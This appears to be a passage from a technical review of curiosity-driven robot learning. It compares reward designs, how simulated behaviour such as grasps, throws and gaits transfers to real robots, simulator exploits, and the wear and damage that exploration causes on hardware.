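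Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *ContactExplorer*, took the amount of force out of the reward almost completely. Their method, released in March 2026, divides an object's surface into regions (32 in the main experiments) and counts how often each finger has touched each region. It keeps separate counts for different positions of the object. If a finger has already touched a region n times, the next contact has a novelty weight of

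w = 1/√(n + 1)

The first contact therefore has a weight of 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Another reward draws the fingers towards regions they have rarely touched. Any force above 0.01 newtons counts as contact, so a light touch and a slam on the same spot earn the same reward.

Liu and colleagues argue that force is an unreliable sign of novelty for hands with many fingers, because simulated contact forces jump and spike. Their agents, which also had a task reward, reached an average success rate of 86% over seven tasks. The task reward alone averaged 58%, and adding a touch-prediction reward like Rajeswar's gave 56%. At 40% of the training budget, those figures were 47% and 34%. This fits their argument about noisy forces, though they didn't measure the spikes.

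They also tested two skills on a real robot hand. In one, the hand replayed actions from simulation and turned an object by 90 degrees. In the other, it had to free an object from a tight row and carry it to a goal. The controller from contact exploration freed the object in 23 of 30 trials and carried it to the goal in 10, compared with 11 and 1 for the controller from the task reward alone. They illustrate failures in which the hand handled the wrong object or lost hold of the right one, but don't report whether anything was damaged.

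*Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (Iten, Proshkin and colleagues, September 2026) returns to ensemble disagreement, but calculates it separately for vision, touch and a combined internal description of the scene, and gives each its own weight. A touch sensor on the simulated gripper supplies a map of pressure and sideways force. The agent received no task reward, so the team could switch each kind of disagreement on or off and see how the agent's behaviour changed.

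With one object in the scene, touch disagreement raised the fraction of time steps that the gripper spent grasping. Without it, the agents rarely engaged with the object. Iten and colleagues show the grasping fractions in a graph, as averages over five runs. They then put four objects in the scene and calculated an effective number of objects grasped:

N = 2^H, where H = −(p₁·log₂ p₁ + … + p₄·log₂ p₄)

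Here p₁ to p₄ are the shares of grasps that went to each object. N is 4 if the grasps are spread evenly and 1 if they all go to one object. N was about 1 with touch disagreement alone and about 2 with touch and vision. The touch-only agent mostly grasped one object, so it was evidently curious about grasping but not about its surroundings. On a real robot, that object and the gripper's fingertips would take most of the wear.

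A further experiment compared rewarding uncertainty about touch with rewarding the amount of touch. The team added these curiosity rewards while adapting a pre-trained robot controller to five simulated household tasks. Rewarding disagreement about touch and vision led to higher average success than rewarding the total touch signal. A reward that grows with pressure may therefore lead to less success as well as rougher contact.

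### Why some agents throw and others hover

These results seem to conflict. Disagreement led CEE-US to throw blocks around, but Iten's agents without the touch term also sought disagreement and left the object alone. The 2022 block study contains the same apparent conflict. Sancaktar and colleagues also tested standard versions of disagreement, random network distillation and prediction error, in which the agent gradually learns a policy instead of planning. These agents hardly touched the blocks in more than six hours of simulated play. In a simpler flat world, where a ball could push four objects, they mostly moved through empty space or stayed at the walls.

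Part of the explanation is which quantities the reward adds up. CEE-US describes its scene with 58 numbers, 48 of which give the positions, orientations and speeds of the blocks. A tumbling block changes many of these at once, so disagreement about blocks can easily dominate the total. A reward based on camera images differs because an arm waving in empty space changes the image too. Touch sensors read zero in empty space, and the models soon learn to predict this, so hovering earns almost no reward from touch disagreement.

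This can't be the whole explanation, because the standard disagreement agents used the same kind of reward in the same block scene and still ignored the blocks. An agent also needs a way to discover that contact is interesting. The researchers mapped the models' disagreement across the flat world and found that ordinary neural networks without contact data confidently predicted that the ball could move straight through an object. Because all the networks made the same mistake, they didn't disagree, and the agent expected no reward for touching the object. The graph networks' disagreement was concentrated around the objects after 25 rounds of training, while the ordinary networks' took more than 100.

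The first contacts are then partly luck, and disagreement rewards further pushes only after those contacts occur. Planning helps because an arm has to travel for several steps before it reaches a block. In the 2023 study, an agent that planned only one step ahead interacted less with the blocks and later succeeded at 30% of throws, compared with 49% for the agent that planned further ahead.

Hovering and throwing may therefore be early and late stages of the same process. In support of this, a version of CEE-US with ordinary networks was much slower to start handling the blocks, but eventually moved, lifted and flipped them about as much as the original did. So an agent that only hovers in a short experiment could become much rougher with more training or a better model.

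### Force, speed and faulty contact

None of the six studies reports peak force, peak object speed or simulator instability among its main results. Four of the teams had contact-force readings during training and used them to calculate rewards, inform the agent or measure how much it touched things.

| Study | Contact and movement | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Sancaktar and colleagues, 2022 | Time spent moving, flipping and lifting blocks | Not reported |
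| Sancaktar and colleagues, 2023 | The same, with a rotation-speed threshold for flips | Not reported |
| Vulin and colleagues | Task performance | Running total, for the reward and the agent's inputs |
| Rajeswar and colleagues | Distance that objects moved | Variance over an episode |
| Liu and colleagues | Task success | Whether it exceeded 0.01 N |
| Iten and colleagues | Time spent grasping, number of objects grasped | Force maps, for the reward and the agent's inputs |

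The variance that Rajeswar's team measured comes closest, but it can be nearly the same for a dangerous blow and ordinary handling. In an episode of 100 steps, a single spike of 100 newtons with no other contact has a variance of 99, and a grip that alternates between 0 and 20 newtons at every step has a variance of 100. The spike might crack a plastic finger, while the alternating force is fairly normal for a gripper that opens and closes.

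The other counts could also include physically unrealistic contact. A block that jitters on a bad contact could rotate fast enough to count as a flip, and a block thrown upwards by an overlap correction could count as being in the air. ContactExplorer registers a touch when a point on the finger is within 5 mm of a point on the object, without checking which side of the surface it is on, so a fingertip 4 mm inside the object could count as a normal contact. None of the teams reports seeing these errors, but readers can't rule them out from the published counts, even though the simulator already calculates overlaps and contact forces that could help detect them.

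To map disagreement, Sancaktar and colleagues placed the ball inside the solid objects, where it couldn't normally go. Disagreement there never disappeared, because the agent couldn't collect data from those places. If a contact error ever let the ball slip inside an object, the agent would receive plenty of curiosity reward, which is a more specific reason to check for clipping.

The simulated scenes also leave out most of the harmful consequences of rough play. In the block experiments, the researchers replaced the table with a large plane so that nothing could fall off. In a separate trial with a simulated desk, they used the models learned in free play to push a block off the edge, and succeeded in 58% of attempts. A real block would land on the floor, and someone would have to pick it up. Nothing in these simulations could break or wear out.

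Even the recorded movements are hard to convert into real forces. The 5 cm cubes in the block scene have a mass of 2 in MuJoCo's default unit, presumably kilograms, which would make them denser than lead. If such a cube fell 20 cm onto an undamped surface with a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, it would hit with a peak force of about 630 newtons. A wooden cube of the same size weighs about 90 grams and would hit with about 130 newtons. Both falls would add the same amount to the time in the air.

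## Behaviours found in simulation and tested on real robots

Liu's team tried two skills on a real robot hand, but CEE-US threw blocks around only in simulation. Researchers at ISIR, a robotics institute at Sorbonne University in Paris, have done a much larger test on hardware. They use searches for diverse behaviour to find ways of picking up objects, then try them on real robot arms.

### Thousands of grasps on three robots

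*Domain Randomization for Sim2real Transfer of Automatically Generated Grasping Datasets* (Huber, Hélénon and colleagues, 2023) used three quality-diversity methods to search for grasps in PyBullet, a simulator built on the Bullet engine. Each collection of grasps took 400,000 simulated attempts. NSMBS, the method from Morel's work, and its successor DC-NSMBS search for varied grasps and check only whether each one holds the object. ME-scs, a variant of MAP-Elites, also selects for grasps that are stable and use little energy.

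The team ran 7,183 of these movements on real robots: 6,815 on a Baxter with a two-finger gripper, 177 on a Franka Research 3 arm (FR3) with a similar gripper, and 191 on a UR5 arm with a dexterous hand. The 32 household objects ranged from a strawberry to a power drill. The team placed each object as close as they could to its position in simulation. The robot then replayed the movement without tracking the object. A grasp counted as a success if the object stayed in the gripper after a disturbance.

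Every movement had worked in simulation, but only 34% worked on the robots, which means about 4,700 failures.

| Search method, robot or object size | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| NSMBS | 31% |
| DC-NSMBS | 33% |
| ME-scs | 41% |
| Baxter | 33% |
| UR5 with dexterous hand | 38% |
| FR3 | 44% |
| Small objects | 38% |
| Medium objects | 44% |
| Large objects | 29% |

Huber and colleagues credit the higher rate of ME-scs to its preference for stable grasps. If they are right, even a simple measure of quality removes some of the behaviour that works only in simulation. The comparison is a little rough, because a method tested on easier objects would also have a higher rate. The same problem affects the comparison between robots. Baxter's rate is too low relative to the others because the team had time to test it with more awkward objects.

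### Why the grasps failed

Some of the failed grasps were clear simulator exploits. The gripper entered a part of the object that should have been solid and lifted the object from inside. Other grasps depended on an incorrect mass distribution. The gripper pushed on one side of the object, making it rise into the air, and caught it there. Even if the real object rises at all, the gripper has little time to close its fingers, because an object that rises 5 cm is back on the table after 0.2 seconds.

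Many failures had more ordinary causes. The simulator used one set of friction values for each object, while a real object often has several textures, so a grasp that held in simulation could slip on the robot. The simulated padlock had such a coarse shape that some grasps closed on a part that the real padlock doesn't have. Other grasps worked in simulation, where the movement was exactly the same every time, but small errors on the robot made them fail. The paper also mentions inaccurate motor models, sensor noise and the dexterous hand's cable, which got in the way of some movements.

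The 66% failure rate therefore includes more than simulator exploits. A grasp that slips may work on a slightly rougher surface, but a grasp from inside a solid object can never work. The paper lists the most common causes of failure without counting them, so the share that relied on impossible physics is unknown.

### Choosing grasps that survive disturbances

The team wanted to know whether domain randomisation could predict which grasps would transfer. They repeated each grasp τ in simulation 100 times, with random disturbances, and scored it by the share of repeats that still succeeded:

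f(τ) = successful repeats / 100

One version of the score randomly shifted the object's position, with a standard deviation of 5 mm. A second added noise to the joints, a third varied rolling and spinning friction, and a fourth combined all three. The researchers based the position and joint noise on measurements of their own equipment but tuned the friction range by hand.

Grasps with higher scores succeeded more often on the robots. The average correlation was 0.27, which is weak but can still be useful. If half of all grasps scored 1 (robust), the other half scored 0 (fragile), and 34% succeeded overall, a correlation of 0.27 would mean that about 47% of the robust grasps and 21% of the fragile ones succeeded.

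The researchers tested this kind of selection on the FR3 arm. They also tried to improve the grasps with a method called TR-ME, which starts from a finished ME-scs collection and runs a second MAP-Elites search, using each grasp's score under the combined disturbances as its quality.

| Grasps run on the FR3 arm | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Five least robust | 38% |
| Random selection | 44% |
| Five most robust | 60% |
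| Five most robust after TR-ME | 84% |

The paper reports these gains as 36% and 91%, relative to the 44% for random selection. The rise to 84% is impressive, especially since the second search needed only 20,000 more simulated attempts. But it applies to the few best grasps on one arm, and a large, varied collection of grasps would probably do worse.

The score also identified good grasps better than bad ones. The five least robust grasps still worked 38% of the time, hardly less often than randomly selected grasps. This may be partly because the disturbances left the contact solver, the object's shape and its mass distribution unchanged.

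The team's scores predicted success more reliably for the dexterous hand than for the two-finger grippers, which fits this explanation. Huber and colleagues suspect that the simulator overestimates how well grasps work when two fingers press from opposite sides. They think varying the mass distribution could help identify bad grasps, but they call designing a realistic variation an open problem.

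They also suggest using the search to test the simulator. A diversity search would produce as many odd solutions as possible. Researchers could then use the robustness scores to find the most fragile grasps, look at what they depend on, and correct that part of the simulation. However, an exploit that survives the disturbances gets a high score, so this procedure would miss it without real trials or a direct check for overlap.

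### Two searches, one mug, 2% and 60%

Transfer rates can vary greatly even when the robot, object and method stay the same. In *E2R*, Huber, Sane and colleagues (2022) ran NSMBS twice on the same mug with different random starting points. On a real Baxter, 2% of the grasps from one run worked, compared with 60% from the other.

The paper's explanation is that once NSMBS finds a first successful grasp, it mostly explores small variations of it. Many of these variations will make physical sense if the first grasp does, but if the first grasp is a simulator exploit, the search may fill most of its collection with versions of that exploit.

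A thousand grasps from one search are therefore not a thousand independent tests. The same applies to the 7,183 grasps, which came from far fewer searches. The overall rate of 34% could have been noticeably different with other random starting points, and Huber and colleagues warn about this variability.

E2R, the new method in the 2022 paper, explores more widely. It separates the approach to an object from the grip on it, and searches for variety in both. According to the paper, favouring diversity in simulation is likely to produce solutions that exploit the simulator's imperfections, and wider exploration makes this more likely. The preliminary test on the Baxter still showed no loss of transfer. For an apple, about 54% of E2R's grasps transferred, compared with 37% for NSMBS. For a can of chips, whose simulated mass distribution may have been wrong, the figures were 12% and 7%.

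These averages cover only three searches per method, too few to show that wider exploration improves transfer. The definition of success was also generous, because the robot tried each grasp three times and needed only one good attempt. A grasp that works 20% of the time would pass almost half the time.

Morel and colleagues had earlier tested NSMBS on a Baxter with five objects and 70 to 100 real trials for each. The success rate was 30% for a mug and fell to 8% for the worst objects. The difficult ones were a toy bowling pin, which tips over easily, and a gamepad, which was fairly heavy and had moving parts that the simulation didn't fully represent. The team had already excluded grasps with unrealistic overlap, the most visible kind of exploit, but most of the remaining grasps still failed on the robot.

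This may be good enough for someone who only needs a supply of working grasps. Morel and colleagues estimate that between 1.6% and 7.1% of all simulated attempts, including the failed ones, would produce a working grasp in reality. A workstation can simulate more than 100,000 attempts in a few hours, so even the lowest estimate would give over a thousand real grasps. They are hard to find among the other attempts without wearing out the robot.

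### Learning where the simulator is wrong

A task reward can lead to an equally large gap between simulation and reality. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, evolved gaits for a small four-legged robot and rewarded the distance it walked in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits covered 1,294 mm on average in the Bullet simulator but only 411 mm on the robot. The standard deviation on the robot was 425 mm, larger than the average, so the robot must have walked quite well with some gaits and hardly moved with others.

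Only two numbers controlled the gait, so the team could make an unusually thorough comparison, testing 5,500 combinations on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulator had four regions of fast gaits, while the real robot seemed to have one important region. Gaits that depended on slipping feet or on balance were especially hard to simulate. But many combinations made the robot travel more than 900 mm both in simulation and in reality, and with these the simulated robot moved much like the real one.

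This led to what the researchers call the transferability approach. The search learns where the simulator is reliable and looks for good behaviour there. One of their measures compares the path of the robot's centre in simulation and in reality:

T(x) = −[sum over time t of ‖p_sim(t) − p_real(t)‖²]

Here x is a gait, and p_sim and p_real are the positions of the robot's centre. A perfect match scores 0, and larger differences score lower.

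To avoid running every gait on the robot, the software estimates T from a few real trials. It describes each gait by the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and the final heading in simulation. For an untested gait, it averages the scores of the tested ones, giving more weight to those with similar simulated results. The search then looks for gaits that combine a long simulated distance with a high estimated T. Every 20 generations, the robot tries one more gait to improve the estimate, for a total of about ten real trials.

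In *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, Cully and Mouret (2013) report the result for the same four-legged robot. The gait chosen after 11 real trials covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality. The fastest gaits covered about 1.5 m in both, but the chosen gait was still better than those found by the other methods, including a search directly on the robot with 20 trials.

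Mouret and colleagues argue that a program can learn to predict the simulator's errors more easily than the real walking distance. To predict distance, it would have to rediscover much of the physics of walking from a handful of trials, but it can often recognise a bad simulation by something much simpler. For example, some simulated robots jump unrealistically when they hit the ground, and the researchers say that a limit on height would identify them. A limit on frequency could similarly exclude very fast gaits, and would have caught Sims's twitching swimmers.

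The method carries some risk for the robot. For each real trial, it picks the gait that differs most from the rest of the population. This is a sensible way to collect information, but it is also a small novelty search on hardware, and the most unusual gait could be violent. The small number of trials limits the danger.

Cully and Mouret combined this approach with novelty search for a six-legged robot. Their search had three objectives for each gait: an end point far from those of other gaits, and better quality and better estimated transferability than gaits with nearby end points. With a few dozen short trials on the robot, it produced several hundred gaits that together covered the area the robot could reach.

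A novelty-seeking search can thus produce behaviour that works on hardware when it is also steered away from the simulator's mistakes. This protection is incomplete because the search saves any gait that is novel enough, so an exploit that carries the simulated robot somewhere new could still enter the collection.

Researchers have since applied the idea to harder systems. The 2020 review *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* describes a flapping robot for which researchers measured how simulation and reality differed across the range of designs. It also describes robots made of living tissue. For these, researchers first added noise to the control system and discarded the designs that failed. They then measured how the remaining designs performed in reality and fed the results back to the simulation as constraints.

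### Throwing a ball and moving a joystick

Throwing transferred much better than grasping. In *From exploration to control*, Kim, Coninx and Doncieux (2019) used a quality-diversity search in the DART simulator to find throws for a Baxter arm. Each throw consisted of 15 numbers: the final position and speed of each of seven joints, and the duration of the movement. The search compared throws by where the ball crossed the plane of the basket's rim and by the gripper's position at three points during the throw. Among similar throws, it preferred the one with the lowest motor torques.

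After 2,000 generations, a typical search had found over 14,000 different throws. The team then placed a basket 28 cm wide in 50 positions, and the real arm used the stored throw that came closest to each. The first throw went in at 46 of the positions (92%), and the other four took a single correction.

To make a correction, the software looks at similar throws in the collection and works out how small changes in the movement shift the landing point. It then applies

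g_new = g + λ·J⁺·(b_target − b_real)

Here g is the list of 15 numbers, b_target is where the ball should land and b_real is where it landed. J describes how the landing point changes with each number, J⁺ reverses that calculation, and λ reduces the correction when the neighbouring throws don't follow a simple pattern. For example, if 0.1 m/s of extra speed moves the simulated ball 6 cm further and the real ball falls 9 cm short, the arm should throw about 0.15 m/s faster. The simulated change only has to match the real one in direction and approximate size.

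The difference from grasping makes physical sense, because free flight is much easier to simulate than the contact that begins when the fingers reach an object. A thrown object is in free flight once the fingers open, and it can be several centimetres off target and still land in a wide basket.

A second task, moving a joystick on a table, shows how much harder it is to correct errors in movements that involve contact. In simulation, the researchers added an error of 0.01 radians, about half a degree, to two shoulder joints and tested 1,000 stored movements. Only 280 still brought the joystick within 10 degrees of its target. The method corrected another 226 within four attempts, but the remaining 494 never got close enough.

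For throwing, the researchers made the shoulder error five times larger and opened the gripper 50 milliseconds late. Of 1,000 throws, 189 still landed within 5 cm of the target, and another 719 did so with corrections within four attempts.

Some of the joystick failures are relevant to damage because the arm hit the table or the base of the joystick in 33 cases. The size of the original error is a poor guide to the danger, since an error of half a degree sent some movements into a solid object. The stored movements had not been chosen for being violent, but they took place close to hard surfaces, as many useful skills on a real robot would.

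Several novelty-seeking agents also threw simulated blocks. The Baxter results support the idea that a real arm can reproduce such behaviour when it doesn't depend on false contact forces. A curious robot that learned to throw in simulation might therefore throw real objects, though perhaps less accurately.

### A curiosity reward that led to useful skills

The ISIR searches all compared whole behaviours, whereas Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity-Driven Learning of Joint Locomotion and Manipulation Tasks*, tested a controller that had learned with a curiosity reward. Their robot, which has four legs with wheels on the ends, balanced on two legs and used the other two as hands to open a door or move a package from a table to a bin.

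The task reward was very sparse. In the door task, the simulated robot earned +1 for each step that the door was between about 86 and 120 degrees open, and nothing for getting closer to that range. It also earned a curiosity reward from random network distillation. The researchers based this reward only on the angles and speeds of the door and its handle, and the robot's distance from the handle, so the robot could not earn it by waving its free legs or driving into another room.

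Without a curiosity reward, none of ten training runs succeeded at any task, and the robot learned to stand still. With one setting of the reward, the robot learned to push a door open in six of ten runs, to pull one open in three, and to move the package in eight. When the researchers applied the reward to everything the robot observed, as in the original method, no run succeeded.

The simulated robot learned in roughly the order one would expect from a curious agent. It first learned to stand, then played with the door handle, then opened the door a little while still playing with the handle. Only after that did it discover the task reward. In the package task, it pushed the package around the table, learned to grab it and wiggled it before finding the bin.

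The researchers then ran the finished controllers on the real robot. It opened a push door more than 15 times in a row and delivered the package more than five times in a row. It lost its grip on the package once but quickly grabbed it again. They didn't test pulling on the real robot, which lacked the hooks that the simulated one used.

This is a good counterexample to the idea that curiosity in a simulator mainly teaches useless tricks, though the number of trials is small. A robot that failed 18% of the time would still succeed 15 times in a row about 5% of the time. A robot that failed 45% of the time would succeed five times in a row about as often.

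Several other features probably helped the skills transfer. The controller reacted to what its camera and joints measured, so it could recover from a bad grip. The robots in the grasping studies replayed fixed movements. The team also varied friction, the masses of the robot and package, and the door's stiffness during training. The better result therefore doesn't mean that skills learned with a curiosity reward transfer better than those found by a diversity search.

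The researchers also tried to make the behaviour gentle. They penalised large joint torques and sudden changes of movement, and ended an episode if the robot collided with something. In the package task, they also penalised high package speed and strong contact forces on the table. An episode also ended if the package touched neither the table nor the wheels, except close to the bin. They say this rule was meant to stop the agent from throwing the package.

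The package's speed therefore contributed to both the agent's curiosity reward and its penalties. To keep the penalties from preventing discovery, the researchers set them to a tenth of their full strength for the first half of training, then gradually raised them. The simulated robot could be rough while it learned how a package behaves, and it became gentler before it touched a real one. Even so, Schwarke and colleagues describe the final motions as "highly dynamic". The real door took 2.5 seconds to open, and the package took 1.5 seconds to reach the bin.

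After training, a controller no longer receives rewards for surprise. The real robot repeated skills that curiosity rewards had helped to find, but it didn't experiment with the door.

### Misses, slips and hard contact

The real-robot failures in these studies are mostly misses and slips. An object slides out of the fingers, a gripper closes where a part of the padlock should be, or a ball lands beside the basket. None of the studies describes a smashed gripper or a broken joint.

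But the researchers weren't measuring violence, and a transfer rate doesn't distinguish a harmless miss from a collision. The grasps from inside solid objects are particularly suspicious, because a real gripper following the same path would run into the object.

The clearest sign of physical wear comes from Huber and colleagues, who remark that less rigid objects could change shape after repeated contact with the grippers. They give this as a reason why the simulated models no longer matched the real objects. They don't count damaged objects, repairs or emergency stops.

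Baxter carried out 6,815 grasping movements, about two thirds of which failed, so serious breakage can't have been common enough to end the study. This indirect evidence is mildly reassuring for similar robots, but it may not apply to stiffer ones, because Baxter was built to work near people and has springs in its joints that soften impacts.

The behaviours tested on the robots were also a favourable selection. The grasping teams ran only movements that had lifted the object in simulation. They left out the search's many other attempts, some of which presumably swing the arm into the table. The other teams set their own limits.

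| Study | Run on the real robot | Limits set beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Morel and colleagues | 70 to 100 grasps per object | Successful simulated grasps only, without unrealistic overlap |
| Huber and colleagues, 2023 | 7,183 grasps | Successful simulated grasps only |
| Kim and colleagues | 50 throws and four corrections | No self-collisions; limits on joint position, speed and acceleration |
| Schwarke and colleagues | More than 20 door and package trials | Penalties for force and speed; no collisions |
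| Mouret and colleagues | 5,500 gaits for the map | Joint angles within 75 degrees of centre |

Kim and colleagues also added a movement after each throw to bring the arm smoothly to a stop. Without it, a fast-moving arm could have put a heavy load on its joints when the commands ended. Their success rate covers only throws that had passed a basic safety check, so it gives little evidence of what the arm would have done on the rejected ones.

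The 5,500 gaits are the closest to an unfiltered sample, because the team covered the whole range of settings, good and bad. They add up to about 15 hours of walking, and the paper reports no damage. But the robot was small and built from a kit, and the controller moved each joint through only one cycle per second. An arm that can set its own speed next to a hard table could damage itself far more easily.

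## Curiosity-driven learning on real robots

The door-opening robot had stopped learning before it touched a real door. Fewer studies have used a curiosity reward to select movements while the physical robot was running.

*Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids* (Frank, Leitner and colleagues, 2014) lists several early examples of curiosity-driven learning on real robots. A robot called SAIL turned its head back and forth, a Katana arm learned to stack a tower, a robotic finger learned to tell surfaces apart by touch, and a one-joint Lego arm learned to reach. These projects kept the movements simple. Some used very simple robots, and others programmed actions such as "pick" and "place" in advance, which left the robot few ways to damage itself.

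### A robot dog on a play mat

In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) put an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The robot couldn't walk, but it chose where to point its head, how deeply to crouch for a bite, and how hard and at what angle to hit with its leg. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether it saw a toy, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it.

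The reward was learning progress, which is roughly the recent fall in the agent's prediction error:

progress = average error a while ago − average error recently

A learning-progress reward is the drop in prediction error for a kind of action, so the reward is 0.2 if the error falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and zero if the error stays at 0.5 because the outcome is random. In a separate simulation, some sounds made a toy move about at random, and a robot with this reward consistently avoided those sounds. A robot rewarded for learning progress should therefore be less attracted to chaotic collisions than one rewarded for prediction error itself.

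The AIBO began by acting more or less at random and hardly ever bit or hit a toy. In the run the paper describes in detail, it then spent a while only looking around, then bit in all directions, then swung its leg without looking at anything. It later began to bite the right toy regularly, and after that it learned to hit the other one.

Each run lasted nearly a day, at about one action per second. The researchers repeated the experiment several times on real robots, then fitted a model to several thousand recorded actions and ran 200 more experiments in that model. The agent reached a period of regular successful biting in all 200 runs and of successful hitting in 78%. These results don't measure damage, because the model predicted only the three sensor values and didn't simulate wear on the robot's legs.

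Unfortunately, the team tracked how often the robot hit things but not how hard. The AIBO could set the strength of its blows directly, so the experiment could have shown whether curiosity leads to harder blows. The account of the experiment mentions no wear or breakage.

### A humanoid that kept testing its cables

The iCub is a humanoid robot with cables that move its shoulder joints, and the relative lengths of the cables make some poses impossible. Frank and colleagues warn that a controller that doesn't deliberately avoid these poses and self-collisions "can and will break the iCub's cables".

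They therefore put a protective layer of software between the curious agent and the motors. The agent chose a target pose q\*, and the layer moved the joints as if a damped spring were pulling them there:

M·q̈ + C·q̇ + K·(q − q\*) = sum of repelling forces

Here q is the current pose, q̇ and q̈ are its speed and acceleration, and M, C and K set the mass, damping and stiffness. The software adds the fictitious repelling forces when the robot gets close to a collision, a joint limit or a cable limit, so the agent could try any pose and the layer would steer the robot away from dangerous ones.

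The reward was information gain, which the software calculated after each attempt at an action:

r = sum over outcomes of P·ln(P/T)

T is the estimated probability of an outcome before the attempt, and P is the estimate afterwards. The paper works out how the reward fades for three kinds of action:

| Further attempts | Reaches the target pose | Always ends in the same wrong pose | Ends somewhere new each time |
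|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0589 | 0.0589 | 0.0589 |
| 1 | 0.0201 | 0.0487 | 0.0487 |
| 2 | 0.0095 | 0.0196 | 0.0345 |
| 3 | 0.0052 | 0.0103 | 0.0283 |

After three attempts, an action with scattered results earns more than five times the reward of one that works. Like most curiosity rewards, this one does not factor in force.

For about 12 hours, the curious agent controlled one arm with 81 poses, 1,296 possible actions and nothing near it. The researchers compared it with an agent that acted at random and one that always chose the action it had tried least. After 4,000 movements, the curious agent had spread its attempts more evenly than the other two, except for a few actions it had repeated many times, which ran the arm into the cable limits of its shoulder.

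This is the best evidence from a real robot that curiosity can pick out dangerous movements. Without the protective layer, the actions that most interested the agent could have broken the robot. They interested it because they didn't end where it had predicted. The interest faded with repetition, but some of these actions gave different results on different attempts even though nothing around the arm had changed. Frank and colleagues attribute this to the mechanics of a light, cable-driven robot or to its built-in control systems. Real physical limits can therefore stay interesting to an agent for longer than one would expect from a clean simulation.

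The researchers then put the iCub at a table for about 50 hours and 18,000 movements. Separate agents controlled the two arms and the torso, each without information about what the others were doing. An arm could reach a low pose if the torso was upright, but not if the torso was leaning forward, so the table was in effect moving relative to the arm. The robot developed a habit of leaning forward and lowering its hands to the table, and alternated between doing this, testing its cable limits and exploring freely.

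The paper describes the behaviour as touching the table, but it's unclear how much of it was real contact. The protective layer could surround the table with a virtual force field that pushed the hands away, and one caption reports only that low poses brought the hand or elbow within 2 cm of the surface. The paper mentions no damage in either experiment.

### A printed arm with two joysticks

Forestier and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, used Poppy Torso, a 3D-printed humanoid. Its left arm had four joints and could reach two joysticks. One joystick did nothing, and the other steered a small second robot, which could trigger lights and sounds by pushing a tennis ball around an arena.

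The agent set its own goals, each a path for one of the objects to follow. It mostly picked objects whose goals it was getting better at reaching, which is learning progress applied to skill instead of prediction. Then it repeated the stored movement that had come closest to the goal, with small random changes. Some goals were impossible because they required the hand or the ball to move too fast. The software made violent swings less likely by turning every choice into a smooth five-second movement, and then returned the arm to rest. The team had also restricted the joints so that the arm was unlikely to hit its own body.

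A run took about ten hours and 5,000 movements. In an expanded version from 2022, *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes*, six copies of the set-up ran in parallel, and some results cover 20,000 movements. The researchers divided the possible end positions of each object into cells and measured the share that the robot reached. These are the medians:

| Object | Random movements | Goals for randomly chosen objects | Objects chosen by learning progress |
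|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 24% | 24% | 23% |
| Left joystick | 4.7% | 18% | 22% |
| Right joystick | 0.9% | 11% | 18% |
| Ball | 0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

The curious arm's hand covered no more of the space than the random arm's, but the curious arm moved the joysticks to many more positions. Most of that gain came simply from having goals about objects. An agent that picked its objects at random did nearly as well with the left joystick and the ball, though clearly worse with the right joystick.

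Reaching more joystick positions doesn't necessarily mean handling the joystick more roughly. The measure doesn't include force, and joysticks are built for people to push around. The robots were also weak. According to the 2017 paper, all the robots' motors used about 1.8 kWh over 13 runs of around ten hours each, an average of about 14 watts. Peak power would have been higher, but the robots were still far less powerful than an industrial arm.

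### An arm that learned to touch things

Sawyer is a stronger, seven-joint arm. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, placed it at a table with three objects and rewarded it for disagreement among the predictions of five models, much like the reward that later led simulated arms to throw blocks. A camera supplied colour and depth images. For each action, the agent chose a point on the table, one of 16 directions, and whether to push or grasp.

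The researchers also changed how the agent learned. A prediction-error reward depends on what the world does next, so the agent has to act before the reward is known. Disagreement depends only on the models' own predictions, so the software can calculate directly which change to an action would increase the reward, without first trying many actions. This matters a great deal on a real robot, where every attempt takes time and adds wear. Sawyer learned to interact with objects in fewer than 1,000 attempts.

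After the curious agent had made 700 attempts, the team tested it on objects it hadn't seen before, with 80 actions per method. It touched an object in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions. An agent with a prediction-error reward and a standard trial-and-error method touched one in only 1%, so a curiosity reward by itself doesn't guarantee contact. This agent differed from the curious one in both its reward and its learning method, so we can't tell which mattered more.

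The gap between 67% and 17% is far too large to be luck in the choice of test actions, but it shows a difference in contact, not in force. During training, the software detected an interaction from a change in the camera image, which a nudge and a hard shove would both produce. The agent also couldn't choose its speed or force, so it had no direct way to find out whether harder pushes were more interesting.

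People put new objects on the table after 100 interactions, or earlier if no objects were left in front of the robot. So the arm could evidently clear the table, but Pathak and colleagues don't report how often it did, how many objects fell, or any figures for force, wear or breakage.

### Wear and damage when robots learn tasks

Researchers who train robots on tasks have written more openly about damage. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz et al., 2021) reviews several projects with robot arms and walking robots, nearly all of which used a task reward.

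The best controller from one grasping project was so sensitive to wear on the gripper's fingers that its performance fell by 5% in as few as 800 grasps on a single robot. Nothing broke and the robot kept working, so a person watching it would probably not have noticed the decline.

Sawyer's curious agent had made 700 attempts before its test, so similar wear could easily have gone unnoticed. With 80 test actions and a 67% success rate, the standard error is about five percentage points, the same size as the loss from the worn fingers.

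Walking robots changed faster, and in extreme cases a learned gait stopped working after a few weeks because the robot's mechanics had changed so much. Ibarz and colleagues name battery level, wear and tear, and hardware failure as major causes of such changes. They warn that gaits learned without restrictions can be jerky or use too much energy, which can damage the robot and its surroundings. They also list falls, self-collisions and collisions with obstacles as dangers that lead to costly repairs. They base these warnings on experience and don't report how many gearboxes or legs the teams had to replace.

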